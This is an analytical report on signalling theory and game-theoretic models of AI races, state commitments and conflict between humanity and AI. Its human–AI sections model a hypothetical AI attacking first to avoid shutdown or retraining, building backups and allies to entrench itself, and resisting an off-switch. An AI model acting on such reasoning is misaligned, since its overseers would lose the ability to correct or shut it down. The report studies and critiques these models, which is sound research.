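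The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973, with education as his main example. A degree can show employers that a worker is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for capable workers. This requirement is a version of the single-crossing condition from monotone comparative statics. The type that the signal is meant to reveal must always need a smaller extra reward to make a slightly stronger signal worthwhile. On a graph of signal strength against reward, a curve joining outcomes that one type values equally then crosses any such curve for the other type only once.

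A cost that is the same for both types is a poor substitute for this difference. Suppose the government charges 4 for registering a warranty of any length. Because the fee helps deter the careless seller, a warranty of 1.5 years is now enough. But the careful seller pays 5.5 in total, up from 2.5, for a signal that is no more informative.

With many levels of quality, the cost that honest signallers pay can be almost anything. Take a seller of quality q that claims a quality of s and receives a payment of s from customers who believe it. Let the claim cost

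D + (s − q) + (s − q)²

D may differ between sellers but doesn't depend on the claim. Subtracting the cost from the payment leaves

q − D − (s − q)²

This is largest when s = q, so the best claim is the true one, whatever D is. For a seller of quality 5, the results are:

| Claimed quality | Net payoff if D = 3 | Net payoff if D = 0 | Net payoff if D = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
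| 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

An honest claim costs 3 in the first case, costs nothing in the second, and brings in 1 in the third. The other two terms keep the seller honest by determining how quickly the cost rises with exaggeration. D is like the fixed cost K in the first section's example of effort. The same exception applies, so a seller that can get 0 by staying silent will do so once D exceeds 5.

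Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general solution to this problem. They expanded a signaller's cost as a series around the honest signal and found that honesty constrains the slope and curvature of the cost at that signal, but not its level. Their solution covers models that subtract costs from benefits and models that multiply the two, as when a bird's chance of survival is multiplied by its number of offspring. Both kinds of model have infinitely many honest equilibria, including some in which the signal has zero or negative cost for honest senders.

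### How biologists came to accept the handicap principle

Biologists were sceptical of Zahavi until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to prove him right. In it, males advertise their quality to females, and a strong signal reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's. A weak male doesn't exaggerate because the extra danger would outweigh the extra matings. Grafen concluded that any characteristic that signals quality "must be a handicap", and Zahavi's handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

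*A general signalling theory*, by Számadó and colleagues, argues that Grafen misread his own model. The signals in the model are both honest and costly, but that doesn't show they are honest because they are costly, or that waste plays any part. They are honest because weak males face a higher marginal cost, which the model assumes. Grafen showed that signals can be both honest and costly, but biologists took him to have shown that honest signals must be costly.

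Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, refuted the stronger claim that honest signals must be costly. They constructed equilibria with honest, cost-free signals for both Grafen's game and Charles Godfray's model of chicks begging for food. They suggested that biologists test the theory by measuring what it would cost an animal to deviate from its honest signal, instead of the cost of the signal itself. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, made a similar point to anthropologists, who had used the handicap idea to explain human behaviour.

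Defenders of costly signalling can reply that some of this dispute is about definitions. Some biologists redefined a handicap as a signal that costs low-quality senders more, and Grafen's model supports the principle under that definition. Defenders can also point out that nobody chooses the cost function in nature. If growing a long tail uses up food for every bird, even the healthiest bears some cost, just as the careful seller had to pay 2.5 for its warranty. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, acknowledge that the classic models' prediction of a particular positive cost for begging chicks is valid if that cost doesn't depend on the chick's condition.

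Godfray's chicks are another good reply, because a cost that is the same for everyone can keep a signal honest when the benefits differ. Suppose begging costs any chick 5, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 3 to a well-fed one. Only the hungry chick begs. If begging were free, both would beg, and begging would no longer show which chick was hungry. Critics would rightly answer that the difference in benefits separates the two chicks, but the separation also requires a cost between 3 and 10.

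These replies support the claim that faking a signal must cost more than it gains, but not Zahavi's claim that waste itself makes a signal reliable. The evidence from his favourite example, the peacock's train, is also weak. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) cites studies that found the train doesn't hinder the bird's movement, though it could still be costly in other ways.

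### Testing the idea on students

Számadó, Samu and Takács also ran an experiment with 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest. In each round, the computer made half of them signallers, of either high or low quality, and the other half receivers. A signaller chose one of two symbols, and a receiver, who saw only the symbol, decided whether to give the signaller a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 if they gave it to a high-quality signaller or refused a low-quality one.

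The experiment had nine versions, each lasting 20 rounds, and every group played three of them. In three versions, the second symbol cost no more than the first. In another three, it cost both low-quality and high-quality signallers 1,500 more, which is more than the resource was worth. In the last three, it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 more but high-quality signallers only 200 more. Within each set of three, high-quality signallers paid 100 for the second symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it.

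| Extra cost of the second symbol (high quality / low quality) | Signals that matched the sender's type | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 200 / 1,500 | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Signals were clearly most honest when the extra cost differed between the types of signaller. The total that high-quality signallers paid made no significant difference. The share of honest signals was 60% when they paid to use the symbol, 57% when it was free and 59% when they received money for using it.

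Even in the best case, the separation between high-quality and low-quality signallers was far from complete. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality signallers avoided the second symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality ones used it. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few for people to learn the equilibrium. They also note that participants kept switching roles, which may have made them more honest because receivers and high-quality signallers both gain from honest signals.

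A defender of the handicap principle could fairly object that the experiment hardly tested it. Using the second symbol cost a high-quality signaller at most 100 in total, a twelfth of the prize. No version included an optional signal like the advertising campaign, with a substantial cost that was the same for both types but smaller than the prize. The experiment is therefore good evidence that differences in marginal cost promote honesty, but weaker evidence that large total costs don't.

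### Costly signals from AI companies

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought costly signalling to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial losses for failing to keep its word, and distinguishes four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost. Only two of the four really fit the definition, because the sender incurs the other two, sunk and instalment costs, whether or not it keeps its word. The examples in the table are CSET's. The last column covers what would make each signal more costly for an insincere company.

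| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Extra cost to an insincere company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models | Lost reputation, if anyone discovers that it skipped the tests |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Investment in testing facilities | None, unless a sincere company gets more use out of them |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | The risk of exposure, since the running costs are the same |
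| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret | Less of the cost recovered, if it has no interest in finding faults |

The timing of a cost is a poor guide to whether a signal is credible. A company that pays for continuing verification shows its sincerity by accepting that inspectors may catch it, and paying more for the same inspections wouldn't make the signal more credible. CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements under sunk costs. A government may send a signal by introducing them, but a fee that every AI company must pay can't distinguish one company from another.

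Product delays are harder to judge as signals. Dario Amodei said that holding back Anthropic's model had a clear business cost because the company lost the lead in consumer AI (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*). Whether such a delay is a credible signal depends on what it would have cost a company that cared only about profit.

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 10 to any company, and a sincere company also values the delay itself at 4 because it slows the race. If the delay costs 9 in lost sales, both sincere and insincere companies would accept it. If it costs 12, only the sincere company would, because it values the reputation and the delay at 14 in total. Above 14, neither would. The delay therefore distinguishes the two only if it costs between 10 and 14, and that range exists only because the sincere company values the delay more. The range disappears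 if the insincere company values the reputation at 15, perhaps because regulators would otherwise look at it more closely.

The receiver also has to know that the signal was real. A company whose product wasn't ready could later claim to have held it back. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability and lists it among the main questions about signals of good intentions. Others include how a signal's meaning varies with context and how it shifts over time as people respond to perverse incentives. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that openness meant as a signal can conflict with privacy and security.

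### When the insincere have more to gain

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds of cost to a much larger commitment. In their scenario, the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to let it dominate its rivals permanently. A rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent this, so the United States would want to show that it wouldn't use its power that way.

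In the model, one state is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose war costs each side 10, and exploitation is worth 50 to an aggressive state, nothing to a restrained one and −100 to the rival.

A restrained state would give up at most 10 to be believed, which is what it saves by avoiding war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 60, because it saves the same 10 and then gains 50 from domination. An aggressive state would therefore bear any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest prove that neither kind of cost can separate the two types, whatever the numbers. This reverses the begging chicks' situation, because the type that the receiver wants to avoid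 now has the most to gain from being believed.

Tied hands and reducible costs work differently because a state that keeps its word never incurs the cost in the first case and recovers it in the second. Suppose a state accepts a penalty that applies only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive state would accept it as readily as a restrained one, so the rival still can't tell which it is facing. But a penalty of at least 50 makes the commitment credible, because even an aggressive state would no longer gain by exploiting its advantage, and the rival then has no reason to attack.

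Here the total size of the penalty does matter, because exploitation is an all-or-nothing choice, and the penalty may have to be enormous. Patell and Guest point out that a sum that seems vast today could be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. Damage to its reputation might not deter it either. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* shows that even cheap signals can survive a conflict of interest if the same individuals keep meeting, but a state that dominated all others might no longer care whether they trusted it.

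One reducible cost that Patell and Guest consider is a deposit held by a third party, which the United States would lose if it broke its promise. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. They therefore suggest housing many of its AI chips in another country. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might take them back by force, but it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time. In their model, a deposit is also riskier for a sincere state than a penalty, because the state loses the deposit if its rival attacks anyway.

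Governments also change, so a restrained state may later turn aggressive. Patell and Guest calculate that its rival will hold back only if the probability of this is below the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated, which is 10% with these numbers. They apply this to tied hands, but there a penalty of 50 would restrain the state even after it turned aggressive. The possibility of change is a serious objection to signals that reveal a government's present character, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint. It affects penalties only if a later government wants domination so much that the penalty no longer deters it.

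The same 10% threshold makes the problem easier in realistic cases. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would abuse the advantage. If the rival puts the overall chance of being dominated at 15%, a set of individually weak measures could prevent a war by lowering its estimate to 9%, without proving that the United States is sincere. Sunk costs would still not help lower the estimate if an aggressive government would pay them just as willingly.

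## Attack or ignore: two-action models of conflict between humans and AI

The players in the models so far have been people, companies or states. Other writers treat a powerful AI as a player with its own aims and ask whether it and humanity would fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present what they believe is the first formal model of this conflict. They conclude that current law would probably put both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, and they propose to avoid this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue.

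### The game

The AI in the model has roughly human abilities and can anticipate how others will act. Its goals differ at least partly from people's. People can't be sure of controlling it, and it can't be sure of winning a fight with them. Humanity and the AI each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so humanity attacks if it shuts the AI down or retrains it. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

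| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humanity ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking than by ignoring the other, by 2,000 if the other side ignores it and by 1,000 if the other side attacks, so attacking is the dominant strategy. The payoffs reflect four assumptions: a successful attacker takes resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one.

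The law gives each side a motive to attack. An AI is the property of the company that built it, and a company gains by replacing a partly misaligned system with a better one. If the system resisted, the government would help the company. The company keeps the benefit of a shutdown but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of legal penalties wouldn't deter it, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose by disobeying.

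Salib and Goldstein defend modeling each side as a single player by noting that standard models of war treat a whole state as one. For AIs, this may not even be a simplification, because copies with identical goals could act as one, and the first such AI might crowd out investment in others. On the human side, they rely on the law to coordinate millions of people. They assume that every attack is all-out because a weaker one would let the enemy regroup. They concede that a stag hunt or chicken could also describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it isn't evidence that humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

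### Rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs don't matter, only how they compare. This is true when identifying the type of game, but the exact payoffs do matter for the remedies. If the AI had a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, one remedy they consider, humans would exploit it instead of destroying it, and the AI would either obey or attack. In their example, obedience brings the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so exploitation by humans and obedience by the AI form an equilibrium.

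If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this solution fails because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, but they have only 3,999 to share. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such rights are too fragile to rely on. They also doubt that an AI would trust them, because whatever the AI gains from these rights, humans lose.

They consider only equilibria in which nobody randomizes, which makes the failure look more abrupt than it is. If obedience brings the AI 1,001 and humans 2,998, the only equilibrium is mixed, and the AI attacks just 0.2% of the time. If it brings the AI 1,500 and humans 2,499, the AI attacks 33% of the time. (This calculation, like the others in this section without a named source, is this text's own.) More generous rights make war more likely here because they make exploitation less profitable. That gives humans more reason to leave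 the AI alone, which exposes them to attack.

Contracts, unlike these rights, increase the total to be shared. A buyer and a seller who can't rely on the courts are also in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing back. If a court makes cheats pay damages, keeping the bargain becomes the best choice. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the victim would no longer be there to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and whoever attacked would lose all future gains from them.

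The next table adds the gains from trade to the original game, on the assumption that each side receives them only if both are peaceful.

| Gains from trade, for each side | Value of peace | Gain from attacking a peaceful side | A side should stay peaceful if the chance of an attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | Never |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | Never |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | −1,000 | 50% |
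| 12,000 | 15,000 | −10,000 | 91% |

If trade is worth less than 2,000 to each side, it makes peace more valuable but not an equilibrium. Above 2,000, the game becomes a stag hunt, and peace is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still one too, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because the prospect of trade doesn't help a side that is under attack. The total value of trade matters because an attack would end all of it.

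Their appendix illustrates the argument with three rounds of trade, each worth 4 to each side, and an attack that gains 10 if the other side doesn't attack. Three rounds of trade bring each side 12, so trading is better than attacking. But this works only if a side that attacks in the last round ends up with 10 in total. If it kept the 8 it had already earned and gained another 10, it would attack, and the other side would foresee this. The example therefore requires either that an attack destroys the earlier gains or, as in RAND's repeated race, that nobody knows which round is the last.

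The remedy also fails if people can no longer sell anything AIs want, or if AIs can fight people without danger to themselves. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep its value longer than many people think. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving some tasks to them and concentrating on what it does best.

They recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a costly signal of peaceful intentions. But people who planned to revoke the rights later might lose no more by granting them than sincere people would, and then the signal would be weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

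### Economic ties, laboratories and governments

*From Conflict to Coexistence* (2025), an unfinished draft posted on a forum, includes versions of the game in which the two sides depend on each other economically, and others in which an AI company or a state replaces humanity. The draft has headings for games with three and four players, but no text under them yet.

| Version | Human side's gain from attacking a peaceful AI | AI's gain from attacking a peaceful human side | Equilibria without randomizing |
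|---|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein's game | 2,000 | 2,000 | War |
| Moderate economic integration | −500 | 500 | War |
| Deep economic integration | −2,000 | −1,000 | War or peace |
| Company whose AI still depends on it | −2,000 | −2,500 | War or peace |
| Company whose AI can survive without it | −2,000 | 1,000 | War |
| State that relies on an AI for its security | −2,000 | −1,800 | War or peace |

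Moderate integration changes the payoffs but not the equilibrium. Humanity no longer gains by attacking a peaceful AI, but the AI still gains 500 by attacking, so humanity expects an attack and fights too. Peace becomes an equilibrium only when neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Replacing humanity with a company or a state doesn't by itself determine whether peace is an equilibrium, since for a company that depends on how much its AI needs it. All the payoffs are invented, so the table can show what peace would require but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

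War remains an equilibrium in every version, because integration never gives a side that is under attack a better option than fighting back.

The draft also calculates that the state and its AI would each attack 77% to 78% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. As in the fishing game, each side's probability is the one that leaves the other indifferent, so the state should stay peaceful unless it thinks the AI is at least 77% likely to attack. That is a high threshold, and making peace more valuable would raise it further. The draft is therefore wrong to take these probabilities as a sign of a strong bias towards conflict.

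The last game in the draft adds an intermediate action for each side. The state can choose managed integration, giving the AI computing power and a limited political voice while making sure it still needs human help. The AI can choose entrenchment, making itself indispensable while building up backups and allies. The state's payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores | AI entrenches itself |
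|---|---|---|---|
| **State attacks** | 500, 500 | 1,500, 0 | 1,000, 500 |
| **State ignores** | 0, 3,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | 4,100, 4,500 |
| **State manages integration** | 500, 2,500 | 4,500, 4,200 | 4,800, 4,800 |

With these additions, mutual ignoring is no longer stable, because either side gains by switching to its new action. Peace is stable only when both sides have switched. The draft calls this the only equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. But by its own table, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side under attack gets 500 whether it fights back or uses its new action. If the new action gave either side even 501 when attacked, mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium.

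### Dividing the stakes

None of these games lets the two sides negotiate over who gets what. The political scientist James Fearon made this possibility central in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* explains, war between rational states is puzzling because it is so destructive. Both would do better to divide the stakes roughly in proportion to their military strength. Goldstein (2025), the same Goldstein as above, applied this bargaining model to humans and AIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

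Suppose the stakes are worth 1, humanity would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce humanity's payoff by 0.10 and the AI's by 0.15. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to humanity and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to the AI. Any division that gives humanity between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both than war.

| Cost of war to humanity | Cost of war to the AI | Shares for humanity that both prefer to war | Width of the range |
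|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.50 |

The width of the range equals the total cost of war to the two sides. The level of cost matters here because war is an all-or-nothing choice, so its whole cost is the marginal cost of choosing it. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, and the width is d. (His stated upper limit for one side's share is actually the other side's payoff from war, which he should have subtracted from 1.)

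Mutual attack in Salib and Goldstein's game destroys two thirds of the value of peace, which would normally leave much room for a deal. The game still ends in war because of the advantage of surprise. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, and no division of the 6,000 available in peacetime can give both sides that much.

The bargaining model can include the same advantage if striking first raises either side's chance of winning by f. Humanity then insists on at least 0.50 + f and the AI on at least 0.25 + f, so the range of divisions both would accept shrinks by 2f and disappears once f exceeds 0.125. The prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs therefore depends on a large advantage from striking first. If that advantage is small, the two sides may be able to reach a peaceful division without any new rights.

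### Why bargains fail

If some division is better than war for both sides, a theory of war has to explain why they don't agree to it or don't keep to it. Fearon's main explanations are private information, which each side has reason to misrepresent, and the inability to make binding commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts by assuming both away, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out the main reasons to expect a war.

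Private information can lead the sides to disagree about who would win. Suppose humanity puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but the AI knows of some hidden strength and puts humanity's chance at 0.3. Humanity insists on a share of at least 0.50 and the AI on at least 0.55, which together exceed the total available. A deal is impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus their combined losses from fighting, or 1.25 in this example. The greater those losses would be, the more the sides can disagree and still make a deal.

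Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about their odds of winning a war against each other. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war, and people have little insight into how AI systems make decisions. Humans and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and both have reason to bluff. Some people may demand nearly everything because they assume that an AI could never resist.

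A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with stakes worth 1, and the winner of a war in the first takes everything in both. Humanity would win 80% of the time now but only 20% later, because the AI is becoming more powerful. With the same costs as before, a war now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.10 = 1.50 to humanity. If humanity waits, the AI will insist on at least 0.65 in the second period, leaving humanity 0.35 at most. Even if the AI gave up everything in the first period, humanity would get at most 1.35 in total, which is less than it expects from war now. The AI would promise more to avoid war, but nothing could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

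If humanity's chance of winning fell only to 50%, humanity could get up to 1.65 by waiting, so a deal would be possible. This fits Goldstein's warning that sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous. He expects AIs to improve, sometimes abruptly, as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps faster still once AIs improve themselves. Some compromises would also shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be less able to resist later demands. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting the growth of AI abilities and finding better ways to measure them.

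War can also result from an indivisible stake. People can't delete 60% of an AI as a compromise. They could hold a lottery with a 60% chance of deletion, which would give both sides the same odds as a war but avoid the damage. But the loser would have to accept the result, so this is partly a commitment problem too. Because the model has only two actions, attack and ignore, it has a single peaceful outcome that can't be adjusted, which makes all the stakes in it effectively indivisible.

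Attacks can also vary in severity, but Salib and Goldstein's model can't represent limits on war. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers limited war if the other chooses it too. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies limit their wars at conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These limits work best when they protect both sides, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect. Goldstein suggests, among other things, giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

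### Options that nobody uses

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows why it isn't safe to leave an option out of a model just because nobody would choose it. In the paper's model, Alice and Bob each choose an AI language model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the bargaining rules.

In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome and gives an equal split a fairness score of 1. Alice and Bob can choose from four AI models, and then Alice releases a fifth.

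| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, under the old rules | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After the release, under the new rules | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new AI model. To keep the outcome from becoming less fair, the regulator changes the rules so that each party knows how much the other loses from delay. Under the new rules, nobody uses the new model, but Alice is better off than before the release and Bob is worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. Bob still gets more than the 0.40 he would have got without the rule change.

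To find out how common the effect is, Shapira and colleagues used a dataset of about 80,000 simulated games between 13 language models. They examined every way of adding one model to a smaller set, which gave more than 50,000 comparisons for each type of game and regulatory goal. Adding a model often helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, neither party used the new model and the regulator changed the rules.

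Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, the effect rose from 25% to 41% of those cases. The regulator's best response to a release may be to both ban a different model and change the rules, so a release can change more of the regulator's decisions.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence concerns a benchmark rather than real markets. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the regulator knows every payoff and will change the rules for the slightest improvement. Each pair of models also played only about 17 games on average under each set of rules, so some of the changes may be due to chance differences in payoffs. The frequencies are therefore less certain than the existence of the mechanism, which one valid example is enough to establish.

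An option that nobody uses can still affect what players do, because they choose partly by considering what would happen if they acted differently. In Salib and Goldstein's trading example, nobody goes to court in equilibrium, but without the court, both sides would cheat. A model can safely leave out an unused option only if nobody would want to use it even if players had acted differently, and observing what players actually do can't establish that.

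Retaliation could play a similar part in their war game. Salib and Goldstein recommend defences such as an imperfect off-switch, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Suppose each side can also choose to stay peaceful but ready to strike back, so that an attacker gets only the 1,000 from mutual war instead of 5,000. If being ready doesn't lower a side's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose this option, get 3,000 each and never strike. An observer would see two sides ignoring each other and might leave retaliation out of the model, which would then predict war.

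Mutual attack is still an equilibrium when retaliation is possible, and peace is less secure if staying ready to retaliate reduces a side's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 100, a side that expects the other to be peaceful does better by not staying ready. There is then a mixed equilibrium in which each side attacks 10% of the time, stays ready to retaliate 47.5% of the time and ignores the other side 42.5% of the time.

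## How people and language models play the race game

Most of the race models in the earlier sections assume that each player works out what its rivals will do and then chooses its best response. A race simple enough to analyse can also be played as a game, and in 2026 researchers published results from having people, and then language models, play one. The game was developed from an older model in which the players do no reasoning.

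### A race among imitators

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled races between pairs of developers from a population of 100. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost of c = 1, or skips them and moves s = 1.5 times as fast. The two developers share a market worth b = 4 a round in proportion to their speeds. If nobody catches a developer that skips precautions, a round pays as follows, with developer 1's payoff first:

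| | Developer 2 is safe | Developer 2 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 is safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Developer 1 is unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The first developer to complete W steps also wins a prize B, which the two split if they tie. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditional, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, so successful strategies spread.

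In a short race, the prize per step is much larger than a round's market income, so only the prize matters. Two unsafe developers expect the same half of the prize as two safe ones, but they get it 1.5 times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety therefore earns more per round if

p > 1 − 1/s

which is 33% here. Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than that to spread. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of rivals, the unsafe developer wins three times as much and does so s times as fast, so safety does better only if

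p > 1 − 1/(3s)

or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would earn more by being safe. B appears in neither threshold, so once the prize is large enough to make the race short in this sense, making it larger changes nothing.

In a long race, market income matters more than the prize. Safe and conditional developers then take over unless the risk is small, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking. Their formulas imply that if unsafe developers have no chance of getting caught, conditional developers can displace them at risks between 25% and 50%, even though two unsafe developers would earn more.

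This advice depends on a questionable assumption: a conditional developer that copies an unsafe rival faces no risk of a setback, even though it skips precautions in every round but the first. By this report's own calculation, if it bore the same risk as its rival, it could displace unsafe developers only when that risk was above 50%, the same threshold above which mutual safety earns more.

The 33% threshold for short races also depends on comparing earnings per round, which makes the doubtful assumption that a developer that finishes early can start another race at once. If each developer cared about its total earnings from a single race with 100 steps and a prize of 10,000, mutual safety would be better at any risk above 1%. Han and colleagues also measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to the public.

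They find that more competitors make the dilemma worse, because one unsafe developer in a group is enough to beat all the safe ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) let each developer compete only with its neighbours in a network. Arranging developers in a grid with four neighbours each hardly changed the results, but unsafe behaviour became much rarer in short races when a few developers had far more links than the rest. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links. Their model also left out conditional developers.

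### People in the same race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model into the online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. Each round used the payoffs in the table above. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

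The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner who had been unsafe in every round then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the treatment, of losing everything earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, and a player who finished behind faced no risk.

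A player doesn't have to take the maximum risk of 90%. The next table, calculated for this report, shows what a player can expect in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

| Unsafe rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 2 | 109 | 97 | 89 |
| 5 | 110 | 77 | 58 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Even in the 90% treatment, one unsafe round adds only 10 percentage points of risk, and it wins the player the whole prize instead of half. A second unsafe round adds another 10 points of risk and almost no benefit, since the player is already winning. Someone who modelled the race as a single choice between always safe and always unsafe would compare payoffs of 59 and 12 and wrongly conclude that nobody would play unsafe against a safe rival.

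Fernández Domingos and Han looked for equilibria among four strategies: the three in Han and colleagues' model and one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. In the 10% and 60% treatments, the only equilibria consist of unsafe play. In the only equilibrium of the 90% treatment, both players start safe and copy each other, so they stay safe throughout. With strong imitation, the evolutionary version of the model predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three treatments. From the second round on, people made them 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

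The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would be safer in the 90% treatment than in the 60% treatment, but found no difference. They added the 10% treatment after seeing the early results. People were less safe in that treatment by a small to moderate amount, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that excluded the first round and controlled for participants' characteristics. The treatments also ran in different months with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% treatment and 23% in the 60% treatment.

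The prediction comes from a game with only four strategies, so the gap between 2% and 56% doesn't show that people played badly. Suppose a player in the 90% treatment faces a rival who starts safe and then copies the player's previous move. By this report's calculation, staying safe throughout earns an expected 59 points, while being unsafe only in round five earns 61. Round five is the earliest round that can be the last, so the player has a 20% chance of winning before the rival can respond. Mutual safety is therefore not an equilibrium of the game people actually played.

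Fernández Domingos and Han brought their model closer to the data by making imitation much noisier. In the best-fitting version, players choose between two strategies almost at random if the payoffs are close, and when one strategy earns 50 points more, they copy it only 62% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han set the amount of noise after seeing how people had played, so the fit is weak evidence that people behave like the model's imitators.

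### Being ahead and being behind

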